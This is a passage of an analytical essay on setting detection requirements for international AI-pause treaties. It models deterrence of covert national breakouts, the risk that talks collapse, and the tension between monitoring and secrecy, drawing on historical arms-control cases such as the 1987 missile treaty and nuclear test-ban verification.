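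*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives each government's reaction from its incentives rather than assuming proportional deterrence. Two countries agree to pause AI development, and either can secretly break out. In the worked example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the agreement and 3.2 from a breakout that its rival doesn't find in time. If the rival finds it and restarts its own programme, the race resumes and the payoff falls to 1.0. A breakout with a 32% chance of being found in time is therefore worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, no better than keeping the agreement.

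So a 32% chance of detection, far below any requirement in the table, is enough to deter a breakout. But at that level 68% of attempted breakouts would still succeed, so a government that relied on it would be trusting its rival to have these payoffs and to calculate correctly. Gan calls the payoffs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values behind them.

The threshold also depends heavily on the payoff from breakout, which at 3.2 is not much more than the 2.5 from cooperating. With the rest of the example unchanged, raising the breakout payoff to 20 raises the detection needed to 92%, and raising it to 100 raises the detection needed to 98.5%. A government that expects a covert win to put it beyond punishment faces a similarly large payoff, and it may accept a large risk of discovery because the penalty applies only if it loses. Deterrence is therefore probably weakest when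 a win would bring a decisive advantage, which is also when the stakes are highest and negotiators most need deterrence to work.

If attempts fall in proportion to *m* in the low-stakes state but don't respond at all in the high-stakes one, minimax regret gives a requirement of 97.4%, almost the same as the original 97.7%. It also gives 97.4% if the negotiators have no idea whether deterrence works in either state. When stakes are high, wrongly counting on deterrence is a much worse mistake than wrongly ignoring it. A 95% requirement has a regret of 6.70 if deterrence fails, while a 99.5% requirement has a regret of 1.81 if deterrence works. Negotiators should lower the requirement on account of deterrence only if they are fairly sure that it would work against a government close to a decisive advantage.

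### Whether anyone would respond

Deterrence also requires a rival that is willing to act when it detects cheating. Gan tests this with risks closer to those in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leading country would rather keep waiting than restart the race, even after catching the other side cheating. The other side can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous.

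A government may also keep a discovery to itself. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson found that states hesitate to reveal a violation when doing so would expose how they learned of it. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the suspension of access to each other's markets. A government could impose these penalties without harming itself much, but they would hardly matter to a state that expected to dominate its rivals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, acknowledges that it doesn't specify what response would deter violations.

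Negotiators can also reduce the temptation to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes choosing the kind of agreement under which defecting first would least improve a country's chance of winning the race. In Gan's example, if both countries commit to equal amounts of safety research, cooperation becomes safer and its payoff rises to about 2.6. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating then falls from 32% to about 27%.

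*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that governments would have little temptation to cheat, because a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each government would prefer mutual restraint to racing ahead but fears that the other will race. Rational governments would then be unlikely to need much enforcement. With the payoffs above, a successful breakout would be worth less than 2.5, so deterrence would require no detection. Monitoring would still be useful as reassurance, since a government that suspects its rival of racing has a reason to race too. But the argument depends on governments fearing even a superintelligence they control, and a government confident in its own engineers might not.

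### Terms too strict to accept

In the detection model so far, the parties sign whatever requirement the rule selects. Suppose instead that stricter drafts are more likely to make the talks collapse, and that the chance of collapse is 5% for a 90% requirement, 20% for 97.7% and 60% for 99.5%. These chances are invented. Without a treaty there is no monitoring, so *m* is 1, the verification cost is zero and the loss equals the stakes. When the stakes are high (200), a 90% requirement gives a loss of 22.3 under a treaty, and the average loss over both outcomes is 0.95 × 22.3 + 0.05 × 200, or about 31.

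| Detection requirement | Chance that talks collapse | Average loss, low stakes | Average loss, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2.5 | 31 |
| 97.7% | 20% | 3.4 | 47 |
| 99.5% | 60% | 3.3 | 123 |

The 90% requirement has the smallest loss in both states, so every decision rule selects it over the other two. This includes the worst-case rule, which selected 99.5% when acceptance was certain. When stakes are high, each percentage point added to the chance of collapse adds nearly 2 units of loss, which quickly outweighs the benefit of catching more violations. In that state, tightening the requirement from 90% to 97.7% would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of collapse from 5% to no more than about 12%.

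The ranking depends on the invented chances. With high stakes, if all three were half as large, 90% would still come out ahead of 97.7%, at 26.7 against 27.6. If they were a quarter as large, 97.7% would come out ahead, at 18.0 against 24.5. The ranking depends as much on how bad the world would be without a treaty. The example treats failure as a loss of the full 200 units, the same as if a rival's project had gone ahead unseen. But a government outside a treaty could still spy on its rival and race to keep up. If failure meant a loss of less than about 96 units, 97.7% would be better than 90% despite the greater risk of collapse. So a government has good reason to hold out for strict terms if it finds an open race tolerable, but should settle for less if it expects the race to be ruinous.

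In the low-stakes column, the 99.5% requirement has a slightly smaller loss than the 97.7% requirement because it is more likely to prevent a treaty, and the loss from having no treaty is only 2 units. A government sure that the stakes are 2 would rather have no treaty than a 90% requirement, which would give it a loss of 2.5. The strictest requirement it would sign is about 80%, compared with about 94% at stakes of 3 and 99.3% at stakes of 5. A government that thinks the stakes of a covert project are low might therefore support a very strict draft in the hope that the other side would reject it.

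### Why stricter monitoring can prevent a treaty

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives the best theory of why strict terms fail. Its model has two states, one of which could arm in secret while the other watches. A deal needs enough monitoring to make secret arming unattractive. But monitoring also reveals the inspected state's military weaknesses, and beyond some level the watching state would do better to exploit them than to keep the deal. If that level is below the minimum needed to deter secret arming, no amount of monitoring will produce a deal.

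The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With near-perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of any cheating immediately and be no worse off than without a deal, while both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman add that the monitoring would never have to be perfect. For AI, this result depends on enough access bringing the chance of detection close to 100%, which may not be possible for chips scattered over many small sites.

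Their historical cases fit the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in yards that spies could watch. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military production and only inspectors could have monitored the factories. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were.

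A government that turns down a strict requirement for AI may be protecting secrets that have nothing to do with a covert project, so a refusal is weak evidence that the chance of an attempt is high. For example, after the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. Inspectors had good reason to go to that office, because it was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. Senior American officials concluded that he still had something to hide, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and information from inspections could have helped those attempts.

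The most useful case for choosing a requirement is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own sensitive plants. In the second round of talks, it proposed permanent monitoring of just one production facility, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing anything about the other missiles made there. Both sides signed knowing that some violations would go unnoticed. The looser terms were one cause of the agreement. Another was that Soviet leaders had decided that their generals' objections to inspections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting the country.

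AI monitoring shares features with both the warships and the aircraft. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how civilian uses of a technology complicate attempts to limit it. Daley borrows their contrast between missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise, and fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A big cluster of AI chips is as visible as a silo, but its uses are almost as hard to tell apart as a fermenter's.

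Detection conflicts less with secrecy when a government can monitor another state without access to its facilities. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, explains that satellites collect the same pictures with or without a treaty, so using them to check compliance creates no new danger. Negotiators who want a higher detection probability would therefore do well to rely on satellites and trade records as far as possible before asking for access to buildings. But Vaynman also warns that better technology can reduce the chance of an agreement if it lets inspectors learn more than the treaty needs, or if the inspected state cannot confirm what they have collected.

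### A ceiling that falls over time

Gan also finds a floor and a ceiling, but for a different reason. Gan's model leaves out secrets, and a country refuses monitoring when it costs more than the country gains from cooperating. Coe and Vaynman, however, think the cost of inspections is usually negligible compared with that of an arms race. AI negotiators might face both ceilings, in which case the lower one would apply.

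The model's main addition is that the room for agreement can shrink while a treaty is in force. Both countries stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret programme that starts later catches up with the paused leader faster. This leaves a given amount of monitoring less time to detect the programme. The table converts the illustrative figures into detection probabilities.

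| Months into the pause | Months a breakout needs to catch up | Lowest detection that deters | Highest detection both countries would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 32% | 49% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 32% | 38% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 32% | 33% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 32% | 27% |

The two limits meet after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If a country took two months to restart its own programme after a discovery, the limits would meet after 10.9 months. These dates depend on chosen inputs, so the direction of each change is more informative than the dates themselves. Even at the start, both countries would reject the 90% requirement that looked moderate in the detection model, because in this example it would cost more than three times what either gains from cooperating.

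This affects the time limit in a detection requirement most. A treaty that gave monitors a year to find a violation would suit the start of the pause, but twelve months into the pause a cheater would need less than nine months to catch up. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time, or an earlier end to the pause. A tightening standard would have to rely on cheaper or less intrusive monitoring, because the highest level of detection the parties will pay for is falling.

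Acceptance can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. Afterward, states that had relied on informal understandings tend to sign lightly monitored deals, while those that had expected deception tend to sign deals with intensive verification. If so, the chances of collapse in the example could change sharply after an election, and a draft that had failed might then succeed.

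### When the parties' models differ

Each government also has its own takeoff model and its own view of how much inspections would burden it. Suppose a sceptical government thinks the stakes are between 2 and 20, because it expects chips or the wider economy to limit progress, while a worried government thinks they are between 20 and 200. Each accepts any requirement whose regret stays within a tolerance at all the stakes it considers possible.

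| Regret each government tolerates | Sceptical government accepts | Worried government accepts | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.3% to 92.1% | 98.4% to 99.2% | None |
| 2 | 77.5% to 97.4% | 97.7% to 99.7% | None |
| 3 | 71.3% to 99.1% | 97.1% to 99.9% | 97.1% to 99.1% |

With a tolerance of 3 units, the governments can agree on a requirement without agreeing about takeoff. The sceptical government would think the requirement too burdensome for the protection it gives, but could still tolerate it.

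The overlap disappears easily. If each unit of monitoring hurt the sceptical government twice as much, perhaps because its data centres also do military work, its range at a tolerance of 3 would be 61.5% to 91.0%. The worried government would still insist on at least 97.1%, so a compromise of 94% would fail both governments' tests.

The methods are still useful for finding out what would close the gap. Here the gap comes from the harm from intrusion rather than the forecast, since the ranges overlapped before that harm doubled. A less revealing way to monitor would therefore do more for the treaty than persuading the two governments to accept the same forecasting model.

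The worried government could also pay the sceptical one to accept a stricter requirement. Moving from 91.0% to 97.1% would cost the sceptical government at most about 2.2 units, or $22 billion at the invented price of $10 billion a unit. The worried government would gain about 11 units if stakes were 200 but almost nothing if they were 20, so it should be willing to pay if it thinks stakes of 200 are at least 19% likely. This calculation brings back a probability, but the worried government doesn't have to disclose it.

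If the ranges the two governments would accept don't overlap and neither side will pay, no method can produce a requirement that both will agree to. Minimax regret could still pick a number from the combined list of stakes, but the sceptical government would reject it. The methods also cannot settle how to weigh one government's losses against another's, which is a question of fairness and bargaining power. Daley argues more broadly that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A government that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to join a treaty that gives its rival warning, however well the parties design the monitoring. So a leading government that believes in a software feedback loop might see the highest stakes of all and still prefer no treaty.

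In Gan's model, evenly matched rivals are harder to deter. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it makes most of its progress by copying and has less to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### "Adequate" verification as a political settlement

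Daley argues that for AI, the cost of monitoring and the chance of collapse increase each other, though the examples above treat them as separate. The inspected state fears what outsiders might learn, so it restricts their access. This leaves doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the treaty in the other country use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive inspections, which makes the inspected state more afraid.

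AI software that spots a forbidden training run could also work out from routine reports how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing base is. The inspected state can't know what future systems might learn from data its rival has stored, so it assumes the worst. In the detection model, each unit of monitoring would then cost more as the requirement tightened. This resembles the steeper cost curve, which lowered the minimax-regret requirement from 97.7% to 87.1%.

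The idea that technical evidence cannot decide what is adequate comes from Nancy Gallagher's work on nuclear testing, the subject of the 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), Gallagher concludes that governments reach agreement when the important players want a treaty and believe that workable verification won't cost too much. She gives two reasons for failure. The superpowers usually checked on each other as adversaries, which increased the pressure to cheat or spy, and opponents of arms control made the real difficulties of verification worse to block it.

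There is good evidence for the second reason. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes proposals that governments made knowing the other side would refuse. Richard Nixon told his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, to insist on on-site inspections if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith later wrote that Nixon must have known there was little or no chance of the Soviet side agreeing. Daley expects the same with AI, where a "killer amendment" could look like an engineering requirement. Anyone who can describe a possible evasion can present it as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

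An explicit model makes this tactic easier to recognise. Suppose a delegation insists on 99.5% detection and accepts the chances of collapse in the earlier example. A 99.5% requirement has a smaller average loss than a 90% requirement only if the stakes are below about 0.15, which is far too low to justify buying any monitoring. The delegation must therefore either dispute the chances of collapse or admit that it would be happy to see the talks fail. Without the calculation, it could claim that it takes the danger more seriously than everyone else.

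One objection is that delegations would bring politics into the model by arguing about stakes and costs instead of percentages, and that each could hire experts to defend its numbers. This worry has some historical support. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) examines the talks of 1982 to 1990 in which the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated how to verify two treaties on nuclear explosions, and finds that people misused technical arguments for political ends. But those talks also produced new verification procedures and changed attitudes about whether the Soviet Union was complying, so technical work can evidently narrow a disagreement even when people misuse it.

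Daley proposes two ways to make the numbers harder to manipulate. The first, which he calls filterability, is for monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the other side collected and kept. The second is to test claims about evasion under threat models the parties have agreed in advance, with disclosed funding, independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. A jointly trusted panel would handle sensitive cases. Nobody has yet shown that filterability is achievable across a whole treaty against a hostile state, and Daley concedes that the tests would achieve little if the parties distrusted the panel.

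These tests would supply some of the figures that the detection model lacks, such as the chance of missing each route and how much each kind of access reveals. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI negotiators can't wait that long and suggests short, repeated rounds of testing instead.
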